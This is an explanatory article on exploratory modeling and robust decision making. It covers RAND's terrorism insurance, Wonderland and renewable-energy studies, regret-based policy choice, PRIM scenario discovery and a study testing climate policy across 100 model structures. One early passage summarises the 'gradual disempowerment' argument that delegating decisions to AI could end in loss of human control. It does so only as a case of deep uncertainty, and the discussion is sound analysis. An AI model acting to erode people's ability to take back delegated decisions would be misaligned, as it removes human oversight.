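# Exploratory modeling and scenario discovery under deep uncertainty

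## Deep uncertainty and the exploratory use of models

In exploratory modeling, analysts run a computer model many times under different combinations of assumptions to learn how their conclusions depend on those assumptions, rather than to produce a forecast. Steven Bankes, a researcher at the American policy research institute RAND, set out the idea in the early 1990s, after years of argument there over what large combat simulations were good for. His colleagues later used it as the basis for a planning method called robust decision making (RDM). Analysts using RDM propose a policy, test it under a wide range of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. Planners have applied the method to water supply, energy, flood risk and defense. Its use for artificial intelligence is still mostly a proposal, and no published study appears to have applied the full method to the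 case in which people hand more and more of their decisions to AI systems.

That case, delegation for short, is difficult for forecasters. Some researchers fear that it ends in a loss of human control, where people can no longer direct or take back the decisions they delegated. Others think this is far-fetched. A model cannot give policymakers a probability that both camps would accept, but an analyst can use it to find which combinations of assumptions lead to loss of control under a given policy, what those combinations have in common, and whether a different policy would leave fewer of them.

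### Risk and deep uncertainty

A motor insurer can estimate how many of its customers will crash this year, but not which ones. It bases the estimate on long records of past claims, and a rival's actuaries would get a similar figure from the same records. This is risk in the narrow sense, meaning that the outcome is unknown but the parties agree on the odds.

Decision theory has a standard recipe for such cases. Let l be a policy, x one complete set of the facts that are still unknown, p(x) the probability of x, R(l, x) the outcome of policy l if x turns out true, and u the value that people put on an outcome. Then

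expected value of l = Σ p(x) · u(R(l, x)), summed over every possible x,

and the best policy is the one with the largest sum.

Deep uncertainty is the state in which the parties to a decision cannot fill in this formula. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* names three things that experts or stakeholders may not know or agree on, which correspond to the symbols on the right-hand side: the model of how the system works (R), the probabilities (p), and the worth of the possible outcomes (u). Disagreement alone is enough to leave a decision-maker in deep uncertainty, for example when two experts are each quite sure of different numbers and no evidence can settle the matter soon.

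For a person deciding alone, p(x) may well never be missing. Someone trained in decision theory might argue that a person can always state a degree of belief, and that any action is a bet on one. This helps much less when a decision has many parties, because one side's degree of belief gives the other side no reason to accept the result. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe two ways in which the usual practice of predicting first and choosing afterwards then goes wrong. Either the parties argue about the projections and never get to the policies, or they settle on a policy that fails when the future departs from the projection.

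One example is the claim behind much of the worry about delegation to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through the piecemeal adoption of AI, without a machine suddenly seizing power. It argues that governments have had to heed citizens partly because they needed their taxes and labor, and that firms have had to heed workers and customers for similar reasons. On this account, that need weakens as AI systems take over the work, and votes and purchases lose some of their force. Competition pushes each firm and government to keep adopting AI, and power gained in one sphere can be used to weaken human influence in another. The size of the loss depends on how much of people's influence rests on being needed and how much on law and custom, which is a dispute about R. Its speed depends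 on how fast AI systems improve and how fast organizations trust them with decisions, and past technologies are a doubtful guide to either. Whether people could reverse it depends on whether they could rebuild skills and institutions after years of disuse, and whether those in power by then would let them. There is no earlier case to check. People also disagree about u, since some would call a prosperous population without influence a catastrophe and others would call it a fair bargain.

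### Models that stand in for a system, and models that cannot

Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, concluded that large simulations had succeeded where experiments could check their predictions. Critics had blamed the problems of large simulations on their size or on the clumsy software used to write them. But engineers had simulated wind tunnels and nuclear explosions with great success using very large models written in FORTRAN, an old programming language.

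*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), an article in *Operations Research*, contrasts exploratory models with models that consolidate knowledge into a package for predicting how a system will behave. Bankes had called these predictive models a year earlier, and later writers call them consolidative. A consolidative model gathers what people know about a system and, once it has passed its tests, stands in for that system. An engineer can use one to test a wing design without building the wing. An exploratory model cannot stand in for the system in this way, because it works out what follows from one set of assumptions when other sets may be just as defensible.

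Most policy questions call for exploratory modeling, and Bankes gave several reasons. The experiment needed to test a model may be impossible, as with a question about tanks in World War III. Historical data may be too thin, theory too immature, or the starting conditions guesswork. The system may also be so nonlinear that small errors in the inputs become large errors in the results. Partial checks, such as testing one component of a model against data, are useful because they reduce the uncertainty, but they do not make the whole model predictive. Bankes suspected that people switch between two senses of "valid", one in which a model either has passed its test or has not, and one in which each check makes it a little more valid.

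Bankes invented a story to show what can happen when modelers ignore the difference. The American military chiefs commission a combat simulation that will include everything. It grows to several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs, with splendid graphics, but cases take so long to set up that the staff can run only a few. Then rival experts contest its assumptions, someone finds that a small change in one input swings the outcome, and repairs take longer and longer until the project collapses and work begins on its successor. The builders treated detail as a substitute for validation, a mistake Bankes called "false-reductionism". Detail makes a model look realistic, but it makes the model harder to understand and slower to run. It can also bias the results, because modelers include what they know how to model and leave out the rest.

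### What an unvalidated model adds to an argument

Bankes argued that the output of a model that cannot predict should not persuade anybody on its own. Each run of an exploratory model is an experiment on the model, and it teaches the analyst something of the form "if we assume X, then Y follows". He compared the computer to a blackboard. Nobody accepts a proof because it was written on a blackboard, but the blackboard helps people work through reasoning too long to hold in their heads, and it lets others inspect the steps. The product of a study is an argument, and the model runs supply some of its steps.

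A single plausible model is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. Suppose an official argues that delegation is always safe because people will notice trouble and take the decisions back. A plausible model in which people lose the necessary skill before the trouble shows is a counterexample, even if nobody can say how common that situation would be. Bankes also pointed to *a fortiori* arguments, in which the analyst chooses assumptions unfavorable to a policy. If the policy still beats its rivals, there is good reason to expect it to win under more favorable assumptions too. The most ambitious use of models is to look for a conclusion that holds in every plausible one. If one policy comes out ahead whichever theory of the system is right, people who disagree about the theory can still agree on the policy.

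Exploratory modeling changes the role of sensitivity analysis, the practice of varying a model's inputs to see how much the outputs move. The variation becomes the main result, whereas in a study built for prediction, sensitivity analysis tends to be an afterthought, with a few extra runs around the best estimate. Bankes thought these spot checks rather suspect. Testing the highest and lowest value of each input is enough for a well-behaved model, but a nonlinear model may fail only in some middle range, or only when two inputs both differ from their best estimates.

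Bankes acknowledged most of the limits of this argument. Nobody can examine every plausible model, so "true in every plausible model" always means true in the models that someone built and ran. Analysts must judge for themselves which models are plausible, and must argue separately that a finding about the models applies to the real problem. A mechanism that no modeler thought of will be missing however many runs there are. Structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the equations themselves, is also harder to explore than uncertainty about numbers. An analyst can vary a number overnight, but changing the equations means rewriting the model, so analysts are tempted to explore the numbers thoroughly and the equations hardly at all. Bankes's remedy was to build several small models for one specific question and add detail only to the parts that earlier runs had shown to matter. This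 makes it easier to try other equations, but it doesn't account for mechanisms that nobody imagined.

### Futures, ensembles and the XLRM layout

In exploratory modeling, a future is one complete combination of assumed values for everything uncertain in a model. A policy is any course of action that analysts test, from a tax to a rule about who may override a machine. The ensemble is the whole set of futures in which they test it.

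Ensembles contain hundreds or thousands of futures, which analysts often choose by Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides each uncertain factor's range into as many equal slices as there are runs, then combines the slices at random so that each run uses one slice of every factor and no slice is used twice. With 1,000 runs, each factor gets 1,000 different values spread over its whole range, whereas a full grid of 17 factors with only three values each would require about 129 million runs.

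Analysts sample a factor evenly to cover the range of possible values, not because they believe all the values are equally likely. The share of futures in which a policy fails is therefore not the probability that it will fail. Suppose a policy fails whenever some factor exceeds 0.7. An analyst who samples that factor evenly between 0 and 1 will find failure in about 30 percent of futures, while a colleague who thinks the factor could go as high as 2, and samples up to that value, will find it in about 65 percent. Both will report the same threshold of 0.7. Because the threshold carries over from one ensemble to the next, analysts describe the conditions under which a policy fails and treat the share of failures with caution.

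RDM analysts set up a study by sorting its elements into four categories, abbreviated XLRM. X stands for the uncertain factors outside the decision maker's control, L for the policies, or "levers", R for the relations in the model that connect X and L to outcomes, and M for the measures of success. R and X have the same roles as in the formula for expected value, M replaces u, and nothing corresponds to p. The table applies XLRM to a real study of terrorism insurance that Lempert and colleagues describe, and to an invented example about delegation, included only as an illustration.

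| | Federal terrorism insurance | Delegation to AI (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| X, uncertain factors | 17 parameters, among them the likelihood of a large attack and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay | How fast AI systems improve; how fast people lose skills they do not practice; what it costs to take a decision back |
| L, policies | Renew the federal guarantee, or let it lapse | No limit on delegation; a cap on its share; compulsory practice for human staff |
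| R, relations | A model of costs to taxpayers, insurers and property owners | Equations linking delegation, skill and oversight over time |
| M, measures | Cost to taxpayers | Share of decisions that people could still take back after 30 years |

### One turn of the RDM cycle

*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim of RDM as better decisions rather than better predictions. RDM is one of many approaches to decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), which Kwakkel and Haasnoot sort by their shared building blocks in *Supporting DMDU*. RDM has four steps, which the insurance study illustrates well because its question was so simple.

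After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which promised insurers federal compensation for losses from very large attacks if they offered coverage against attacks of every size. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the act, and members wanted to know whether renewal would cost taxpayers money or save it.

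The first step is to structure the decision by filling in the four letters, which the decision makers are supposed to do together with the analysts. The second step is to generate cases. RAND's team ran its model over thousands of combinations of the 17 parameters. The team had estimates of the likelihood of attacks from a commercial firm, Risk Management Solutions, but it varied the likelihood of a large attack relative to the firm's figure. It had no basis for estimating how future Congresses would behave, so it varied compensation for uninsured owners from 0 to 100 percent of losses.

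In the third step, scenario discovery, analysts search the database of runs for a few simple conditions that separate the futures in which a policy fails from those in which it succeeds, usually with an algorithm such as PRIM (the Patient Rule Induction Method). Two of the 17 parameters accounted for most of the separation: the probability of an attack with losses above $40 billion (about twice the losses of September 11) and the amount Congress would pay to owners without insurance. A forecaster would have had to supply that probability at the start, but here it was one axis of a chart. A member of Congress could find her own estimate of the danger on the chart and see which policy would be cheaper if she was right.

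In step four, the decision makers compare the policies, often by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available one would have done. The insurance study compared only taxpayer costs, and renewal was cheaper over a very wide range of assumptions. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded the opposite. Both had assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing after a large attack, and Lempert and colleagues report that at almost any other level of compensation, the two agencies would have found renewal cheaper.

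Congress renewed the act. RAND's researchers say that their analysis contributed significantly to the debate, but this is their assessment of their own work, and the vote alone does not confirm it. Nobody could check the model's cost figures either, because the events they covered did not occur. The disagreement with the two agencies is better evidence for the method, because it does not require a forecast to come true. The agencies had assumed a single value for a quantity nobody knew, and the result depended on that value.

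The analysts in this account compared two policies already before Congress. In RDM, when every policy under consideration fails under some conditions that matter, the analysts take those conditions back to step one, the parties draft a new policy to address them, and the analysts run it through the ensemble. They repeat this until the decision makers settle on a policy whose remaining failures they are willing to accept.

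## Climate and growth over a century: choosing policies by regret

The insurance study compared two given policies, but RAND's older work on climate and economic growth went further. The researchers found that every policy they first tried failed under some plausible assumptions, and they used those failures to design better policies.

Lempert, the atmospheric scientist Michael Schlesinger and Bankes made an early attempt at this in RAND's *When We Don't Know the Costs or the Benefits* (1996). Most quantitative studies of climate policy at the time tried to predict which plan for cutting greenhouse gases would best balance long-term costs and benefits. The three researchers thought the uncertainties were too large for anyone to rely on such a prediction. They linked a climate model to an economic model and ran the pair over a wide range of assumptions, including large or abrupt climate changes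 and technological breakthroughs that would make emission cuts far cheaper than expected.

Lempert, Schlesinger and Bankes compared three policies, two of them fixed. "Do-a-Little" suits a decision maker who expects mild consequences from climate change, and "Emissions-Stabilization" suits one who expects serious ones. Each did well where its supporters' expectations were right and failed badly where they were wrong. The third policy was adaptive, with changes specified in advance and triggered by observable measures that planners call signposts, here drawn from the climate and the economy. It avoided the large errors of both fixed policies. This did not surprise the researchers. A policy that can correct itself ought to beat two that cannot, provided that the signs appear in time and the correction is affordable. A later RAND study, from 2003, treated both conditions as uncertain.

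### Regret and the worst case

Comparing policies over a whole ensemble takes a score that works in good futures and bad ones alike. Raw performance is a poor choice, because a dreadful future makes every policy look dreadful and a lucky one flatters them all. Regret takes out the luck, because it compares policies only within the same future. In symbols,

regret of policy j in future f = max over j′ of P(j′, f) − P(j, f)

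where P is performance on some chosen measure and j′ runs over every policy under consideration. The best policy in a future has a regret of zero there. Some analysts divide the result by the best performance to get relative regret, since falling $100 short is more serious when the best policy earns $200 than when it earns a million.

The table works this out for an invented choice between slow and fast emission cuts, with performance in arbitrary points.

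| | Mild warming | Moderate warming | Severe warming | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cuts, performance | 10 | 8 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Fast cuts, performance | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Slow cuts, regret | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Fast cuts, regret | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2.3 | 4 |

Slow cuts perform better on average, but their worst regret is 5, against 4 for fast cuts. Fast cuts are therefore the better choice under minimax regret, the rule of choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The two rules give different results because gains in two futures can offset the loss in the third when performance is averaged, while minimax regret depends only on each policy's largest regret.

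Average regret, on the other hand, ranks policies in the same order as average performance, as long as both averages use the same weights for the futures. This is because the best score in each future (10, 8 and 5) is the same whichever policy is being judged.

The statistician L. J. Savage offered minimax regret around 1950 as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about probabilities but can agree that some policy's largest loss would be tolerable. He also listed its faults, which *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) repeats. It can give too much weight to an unlikely catastrophe. It ignores how many people hold a view, and participants can manipulate it by lying about the weight they give to each future. The result also depends on which policies are compared. Suppose someone adds a third policy, no cuts, which scores 16 under mild warming and 0 otherwise.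 The worst regret is now 6 for slow cuts, 10 for fast cuts and 8 for no cuts. The rule's choice changes from fast cuts to slow cuts, even though the scores for both are unchanged and the rule rejects the added policy.

Lempert and colleagues therefore used regret more loosely. They called a policy robust if its regret was small over a wide range of futures and on several measures of success. They also tried to describe the futures in which its regret was large, so that people could judge for themselves how much those futures mattered.

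### A century in a toy model

In the 2003 study, researchers asked what near-term policy would help secure both strong economic growth and a healthy environment through the twenty-first century. One camp expected pollution and resource use to end in catastrophe unless governments acted at once. Another expected human ingenuity to overcome almost any environmental limit, and worried more about policies that would slow growth and keep people poor. The researchers meant the study to demonstrate the method and made no recommendations. A group of RAND experts stood in for the stakeholders.

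The RAND team used a small simulation called Wonderland, which tracks the economy, the population and the environment. In Wonderland, growing wealth and population raise pollution, while innovation reduces the pollution per unit of output at a speed called the decoupling rate. If the economy grows faster than decoupling can offset, pollution rises. Past a certain threshold, pollution damages the environment's carrying capacity, and nobody in the model can see the threshold until pollution has crossed it. The team's version divided the world into a rich North and a developing South and had 43 uncertain parameters, which the team restricted to values that could reproduce past trends and a range of published forecasts. Lempert and colleagues found that none of the more detailed models they surveyed could produce a wide enough variety of futures, and that the complicated ones were hard to alter.

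The team also changed the model so that decisions are split between generations. People in the present choose a policy without knowing any of the uncertain values. That policy stays in force until a later generation notices damage to the carrying capacity and chooses whatever suits it best. It may speed up decoupling, or it may protect itself and let the environment degrade. How quickly it notices the damage, how much it cares about nature and how heavily it discounts the future were all uncertain factors. Almost any present policy would have looked safe if the team had assumed that later generations would choose wisely.

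The team used four measures of success to represent different values. The narrowest counted only income and life expectancy in the North. The broadest, called "World Green", counted income, life expectancy and the state of the environment everywhere. Each measure gives an average yearly rate of improvement, with later years counting for less. For scale, the team also scored the past on the worldwide measure without the environment. The twentieth century scored 2.1 percent a year, and the depression and war years of the 1930s and 1940s scored less than 1 percent. A regret of one percentage point is therefore roughly the difference between the twentieth century and a century of years like the 1930s and 1940s.

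### Why the fixed policies failed

The first policies sped up decoupling by a fixed amount, through measures such as a pollution tax. The increase could be 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in the North and, independently, in the South, which gave 16 policies. These included "Stay the Course" (no increase in either region), "Slight Speed-Up" (one point in each) and "Crash Effort" (two points in the North and four in the South).

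The team mapped each policy's regret across 121 futures, varying the economic growth rate and the decoupling rate that would occur without any policy, and holding everything else at a middling value. On the narrow Northern measure, Slight Speed-Up had mild regret almost everywhere, but on World Green it had severe regret wherever economic growth outpaced decoupling. Crash Effort did well in those futures but wasted a great deal of money where innovation would have solved the problem unaided. The team then varied the other parameters as well and found, for each of the 16 policies, a wide range of futures with severe regret on at least one measure.

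Any fixed increase has the same problem, because the increase needed equals the gap between growth and decoupling, which nobody knows in advance. An increase of one percentage point is too small if the gap is three points and unnecessary if there is no gap.

The study also gives a good reason to use large ensembles. The Global Scenario Group, an international team that writes stories about the world's future, had published three families of scenarios, including a bleak one called Barbarization. Lempert and colleagues reproduced one scenario from each family in Wonderland and tried Slight Speed-Up in all three. Its regret never exceeded 0.1 percent on any of the four measures, and under it even Barbarization became a fairly ordinary century. A planner who tested policies against only those three scenarios could well have adopted it. But the three are close together on the map of all 121 futures,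 and Slight Speed-Up fails badly in futures only slightly worse than Barbarization.

### From milestones to a safety valve

For the second round, the team replaced fixed amounts with milestones, which set a result and leave the effort open. The strictest, "No Increase", required society to adjust its policies each year so that from 2010 decoupling kept pace with economic growth in both regions. This required no effort in futures where decoupling was already fast enough, and more effort as the gap between growth and decoupling widened. On the maps, No Increase had low regret nearly everywhere except in the corner with very high growth and very slow decoupling.

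The team then looked for futures in which No Increase would fail. A computer search started from 500 random points and moved step by step toward higher regret, producing 1,502 futures. The team discarded 837 because their population figures for 2050 were implausible, and chose the one with the highest regret from the remaining 665. In that future, speeding up decoupling in the South costs about ten times as much as past environmental protection did. The South's economy would otherwise grow at 7.5 percent a year, and the environment can absorb nearly ten times the current pollution. No Increase still forces the South to meet its milestone, and the South's economy collapses. The World Green score is −7 percent under No Increase and 6 percent under a policy with the same milestone for the North and none for the South, so No Increase has a regret of 13 percentage points.

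Lempert and colleagues admitted that much of this future was questionable. It requires a government to hold on to a target while its economy collapses, and without the policy the South would end the century far richer than the North. They kept it in the analysis because it is an extreme version of what one camp in the debate feared, that overzealous environmental policy would destroy growth that poor countries could otherwise have had. The policy, No Increase, also fails under milder assumptions. With growth and environmental resilience still at their worst-case values, but decoupling at a fairly normal 1.8 percent a year, it fails once costs in the South exceed about three times their historical level. Even people who find the worst case absurd have reason to reject the policy if they believe the milder combination.

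"Safety Valve" was designed to correct this failure. It has the same milestone as No Increase, but if meeting it would cost a region more than 1 percent of its GDP in a year, the region relaxes the milestone until the cost falls to that limit. The signpost is the yearly cost. Safety Valve performed about as well as No Increase over most of the map and much better in the corner where No Increase had failed.

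The team calculated the regret of the fixed policies against other fixed policies, and the regret of No Increase against other milestone policies. Because regret depends on which policies are compared, a cleaner map for No Increase doesn't prove that it beats Slight Speed-Up. Lempert and colleagues do write that the milestone policies generally performed better than the fixed ones, but the maps alone cannot establish this.

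Safety Valve failed in some futures too. Its regret depended most on how much pollution the South could sustain and on how much later Southern governments cared about the environment. The team then turned to probabilities, which it had avoided until then, instead of drafting another policy. It asked how likely the bad futures would have to be before a rival policy became the better choice. In the invented table, for example, if mild and moderate warming are equally likely, fast cuts have the higher expected performance only when severe warming is more than about 41 percent likely. Two people who disagree about how likely severe warming is can both use that figure, much as members of Congress could use the chart in the insurance study.

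Lempert, David Groves and their colleagues returned to the pollution problem in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (2006), published in *Management Science*. The paper made RDM more systematic at the step between finding a promising policy and improving it. The team used PRIM to find clusters of futures in which a policy was vulnerable, then weighed what it would cost to hedge against them. In 2003 it had relied on searches for single worst cases and on maps whose axes it had to choose.

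### The same numbers in different equations

The 2003 study tested policies only in the Wonderland model. The team varied 43 numbers in the model but hardly changed the equations connecting them. If the real economy or environment works differently, a policy could have low regret in every future tested and still fail. Lempert and colleagues wrote that the model lacked the detail needed to compare real policies. For example, it left out education and scientific research, so they could not test whether investing in either would help.

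In climate economics, the models at issue are integrated assessment models, which join an economy to a climate so that emissions warm the planet and warming harms the economy. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, separates uncertainty about their parameters from uncertainty about scenarios, such as the future path of population, and from structural uncertainty. The most popular of these models is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus first developed in 1992. In the 2016 version, the share of output that survives a warming of T degrees is

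1 / (1 + aT + bT²)

Changing a or b is the kind of exploration that the Wonderland study did, but it cannot remove the formula's assumption that warming takes a slice out of each year's output and has no direct effect on how fast the economy grows. Other economists think that warming slows growth itself, which would make the losses over a century much larger. As an illustration, if warming takes 5 percent of output every year, the economy in year 100 is 5 percent smaller than it would have been. If warming instead lowers the growth rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, the economy in year 100 is about 39 percent smaller. An analyst who uses only the first kind of equation will miss the losses that build up through slower growth.

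### One hundred model structures

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough answer so far to the objection about structure. They divided the integrated assessment model into four modules and collected published versions of each: five scenarios for population, income and emissions; two climate models; two sets of costs for cutting emissions (abatement costs); and five damage functions, which turn warming into economic loss. All combinations of these give 5 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 100 structures.

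For each of the 100 model structures, the researchers worked out the best path of emission cuts from 2020 to 2300, assuming that structure was correct. They then treated the structures as possible futures and ran each of the 100 resulting policies in every future, for 10,000 combinations. Where a module had uncertain parameters with published probabilities, they drew many values and averaged the results, but they assigned no probabilities to the structures themselves. They calculated each policy's regret in every future and chose the policy whose largest regret was smallest.

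The minimax policy brings net CO2 emissions to zero in 2050 and makes them negative afterwards. Among the candidate policies, each based on a single structure, the earliest reaches zero in 2040, while about 80 percent reach it only after 2050, including about 30 percent that take until after 2100. The policies based on the structures closest to two well-known models, the 2023 version of DICE and the newer GIVE, cut emissions more slowly than the minimax policy. So does the policy that maximizes average welfare over all 100 structures, which reaches zero nearly thirty years later than the minimax policy.

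The minimax policy's faster cuts lower the worst-case warming more than the average. Peak warming under this policy averages 2.2°C over the 100 futures and never exceeds 2.6°C. Over all 10,000 combinations, the average is not much higher, at 2.6°C, but the worst case is 5°C.

This is because emitting too much causes far more regret than emitting too little. Rennels and colleagues compared policies that allowed about 500 billion tons of carbon too much for the future that occurred with policies that allowed about 500 billion tons too little. Allowing too much caused about four times as much regret on average, and about fifteen times as much in the worst case. Most of the highest regrets came from one damage function, estimated by Marshall Burke and colleagues in 2015, in which warming slows economic growth. Optimistic assumptions about future emissions also did harm, because they led to slow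 policies that performed badly when emissions turned out high. The main findings held with a higher discount rate.

Rennels and colleagues attribute the faster cuts to the switch from maximizing expected welfare to avoiding regret, but their comparison probably does not show this. They also looked for the candidate with the smallest average regret, and it nearly matched the minimax policy up to 2050. With equal weights, that candidate also has the highest average welfare, as in the invented table. Someone with no special aversion to regret, choosing among the same 100 candidates, would therefore also have picked a policy that reaches zero in 2050. The slower policy based on average welfare came from a separate calculation that could choose any path. The gap between it and the candidate with the smallest average regret must have some other cause, perhaps that one search was limited to the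 100 candidates. Regret aversion may still explain why the minimax policy removes so much CO2 after 2050, while the candidate with the smallest average regret waits several decades longer.

The asymmetry between the two kinds of mistake is probably the more useful result. It depends on what went into the modules, but not on this point.

### What the hundred structures share

The 100 structures are less independent than their number suggests, because the researchers built them all from 14 parts, several of which are related. Both versions of the abatement costs come from the 2016 version of DICE and differ only in whether the world can start removing more CO2 than it emits after 2050 or after 2100. Two of the five damage functions are variants from a single literature review, and a third comes from the 2023 version of DICE. One of the two climate models, FaIR, belongs to the same family as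 the climate module that Nordhaus and Lint Barrage put into the 2023 version, according to Cai. All 100 structures use the same welfare formula, and in all of them warming causes harm by changing GDP.

The shared abatement costs matter most, because they directly affect the asymmetry. The study models several outcomes of cutting emissions too slowly, but essentially only one set of costs for cutting them quickly. One of those outcomes is a disaster, so cutting too slowly can produce enormous regret, while cutting too quickly cannot lead to anything comparable. Rennels and colleagues did vary some of the cost parameters, but they averaged over them within each structure, so a future in which cuts are extraordinarily expensive never appears as a separate case. In the Wonderland study, No Increase failed in this kind of future. The asymmetry might survive a wider range of costs, since damage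 to growth accumulates for centuries, but the study cannot show how large it would be. The researchers name the shortage of usable cost functions as a significant limit on their work.

Other gaps have the opposite effect. Rennels and colleagues allow for a rapid breakup of the Antarctic ice sheet in their sea level estimates, but they list climate tipping points in general as something still to add. Cai describes an extension of DICE with five tipping points that can trigger one another. Including them raised the estimated harm from an extra ton of CO2 emitted today nearly eightfold. Adding such structures to the hundred would probably strengthen the case for fast cuts.

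Each candidate policy also sets a path in advance and follows it to 2300, whatever people learn in the meantime. Rennels and colleagues made this choice to keep the calculation manageable and left learning for later research. They therefore did not test policies that change course when specified signs appear, the kind that performed best in both the 1996 and 2003 studies.

Regret cannot reveal an error that all the structures share, because it measures how much better another policy would have done in the same future. If the DICE cost curve is wrong, it is wrong in all 100 futures. Adding one set of abatement costs from outside the DICE family would test the asymmetry better than adding another hundred combinations of the same 14 parts.

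## A renewable energy requirement: finding the conditions of failure with PRIM

In the Wonderland study, the researchers had to choose which two of the 43 uncertain parameters to map, whereas in scenario discovery an algorithm picks out the factors that matter.

Benjamin Bryant and Lempert set out the procedure in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010). Their example was "25 x '25", a proposed requirement that a quarter of American electricity and motor fuel come from renewable sources by 2025. The Energy Future Coalition, an environmental group, had asked RAND what the requirement would cost.

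### The requirement and its 882 futures

*Managing Risks of Aggressive Policies to Promote Technology Transitions* (Lempert, 2008) describes RAND's model, a small simulation that balances supply and demand for electricity and motor fuels in 2025. It ranks renewable sources by cost, substitutes them for fossil fuels up to the required share, calculates the new prices, and then adjusts how much consumers buy. The two markets are linked because both use biomass, such as wood, grasses and crop stalks, which power plants can burn and refineries can turn into ethanol. *Impacts on U.S. Energy Expenditures and Greenhouse-Gas Emissions of Increasing Renewable-Energy Use* (Toman, Griffin and Lempert, 2008) uses a projection from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics office, as the comparison case without the requirement.

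RAND first studied this question in 2006 and got it wrong. That study ran 1,500 cases, and the most extreme changed energy spending by no more than 6 percent, or about $75 billion, according to American City & County's *25 Percent Renewable Energy by 2025 Possible for USA*. RAND then withdrew the report because of errors in the computer model and the numerical assumptions, according to FMLink's *RAND study says major tech progress needed for 25 percent renewable energy* (2008). In the replacement study, a case with the EIA's assumptions, which were not extreme, already added about $77 billion ($9 billion for electricity and $68 billion for fuels). Running 1,500 cases had not protected the first study from the model's errors, because all of them used the same faulty model.

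The replacement study varied 19 factors over 2,582 futures. For their article, Bryant and Lempert used a smaller set of 882 futures and the nine factors that concern motor fuels. They counted the 89 futures with high costs as failures. That is almost exactly a tenth of the set, which suggests that they chose the cutoff to mark the costliest tenth rather than a cost that anyone had called unaffordable. If so, the failure rate is 10 percent by construction and cannot be used to estimate how often the policy would prove too expensive. The analysis is useful for identifying which futures fail.

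### How PRIM finds a box

The statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published PRIM in 1999 as a general tool for finding regions of a dataset where some quantity is unusually high. For scenario discovery, analysts give each failing future a 1 and every other future a 0. The average inside a region is then the share of its futures that fail, which is called the region's density.

PRIM starts with a box that contains every future. In the energy data, this box has a density of 89/882, or about 10 percent. For each factor, the algorithm then tests cutting a thin slice off either end of the box, which removes the futures with the lowest or the highest values. Bryant and Lempert set the slices at 10 percent of the futures in the box, so the first cut removes about 88. PRIM calculates the density that each cut would leave and makes the cut that leaves the highest density.

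Suppose the 88 futures in which extra biomass is cheapest contain no failures. Removing them leaves 89 failures among 794 futures, a density of 11.2 percent. Suppose also that the 88 futures at one end of an unimportant factor's range contain 9 failures, which is about average. Removing those instead would leave the density unchanged at 10.1 percent, so PRIM removes the futures with the cheapest biomass. It then repeats the search inside the smaller box, removing a tenth of the remaining futures each time.

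PRIM is called "patient" because it takes these small steps. If each cut removes 10 percent of the remaining futures, PRIM takes about 22 cuts to get down to a tenth of the original set. An algorithm that halved the data at each step would need only three or four cuts, and one bad early choice would affect every cut after it.

Peeling can still remove a little too much, because PRIM sets the early limits before it has found the later ones. An optional stage called pasting corrects this by adding thin slices back at the edges wherever that raises the density.

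The algorithm records every box it produces, and this record is called the peeling trajectory. It begins with the whole ensemble and ends with a small box full of failures. The analyst chooses a box in between. The manual for sdtoolkit, Bryant's version of PRIM for scenario discovery, describes an interactive session in which the user compares candidate boxes on a chart, picks one, and may drop some of its limits. The software then removes the futures inside that box and runs PRIM again on the rest, in case the other failures form a second group. The user can repeat this until the boxes together contain enough of the failures, or until the search finds no other box worth keeping.

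### Coverage, density and interpretability

Three measures guide the choice of box. Two are simple fractions:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures in the ensemble

density = failures inside the box / all futures inside the box

The third is interpretability, which has no agreed formula. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) requires only that it fall as the number of boxes and the number of factors they limit rise.

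*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the widely used open-source package EMA Workbench, repeats the analysis on the same 882 runs, which Bryant shared. Its results differ slightly from the article's because the two programs break ties and score cuts differently, but the conclusions are the same. The table compares four boxes from the repeated analysis.

| Box | Factors limited | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
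|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ensemble | 0 | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% |
| Box chosen on the trajectory | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| The same box with one limit dropped | 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |
| End of the trajectory | 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |

Every future in the last box is a failure, but the box misses almost half of the failures, and a policymaker would have to remember its six conditions. A larger box takes in more failures, but near the edge of the failing region it also takes in successes. An analyst can partly avoid this trade-off by adding limits or by replacing one large box with several small ones, but the description then gets harder to follow. Bryant concluded that no formula could weigh the three measures for every purpose, so his software displays the trade-off and leaves the choice to the user.

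In *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, Kwakkel (2018) objected that PRIM optimizes only density, and that analysts consider coverage and interpretability only when they inspect the results. He proposed searching for boxes that trade off all three measures from the start. The boxes found this way were only slightly better than those found by using PRIM carefully.

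The analysts settled on the box with three limits:

| Factor | Range explored | Limit in the final box |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of low-cost biomass, million tons | 450 to 1,000 | below 756 |
| Price of biomass beyond that supply, per ton | $90 to $200 | above $150 |
| Elasticity of fuel demand | −0.8 to −0.2 | between −0.42 and −0.2 |
| Cost of turning biomass into fuel, per unit of input | $67 to $134 | above $73, then dropped |
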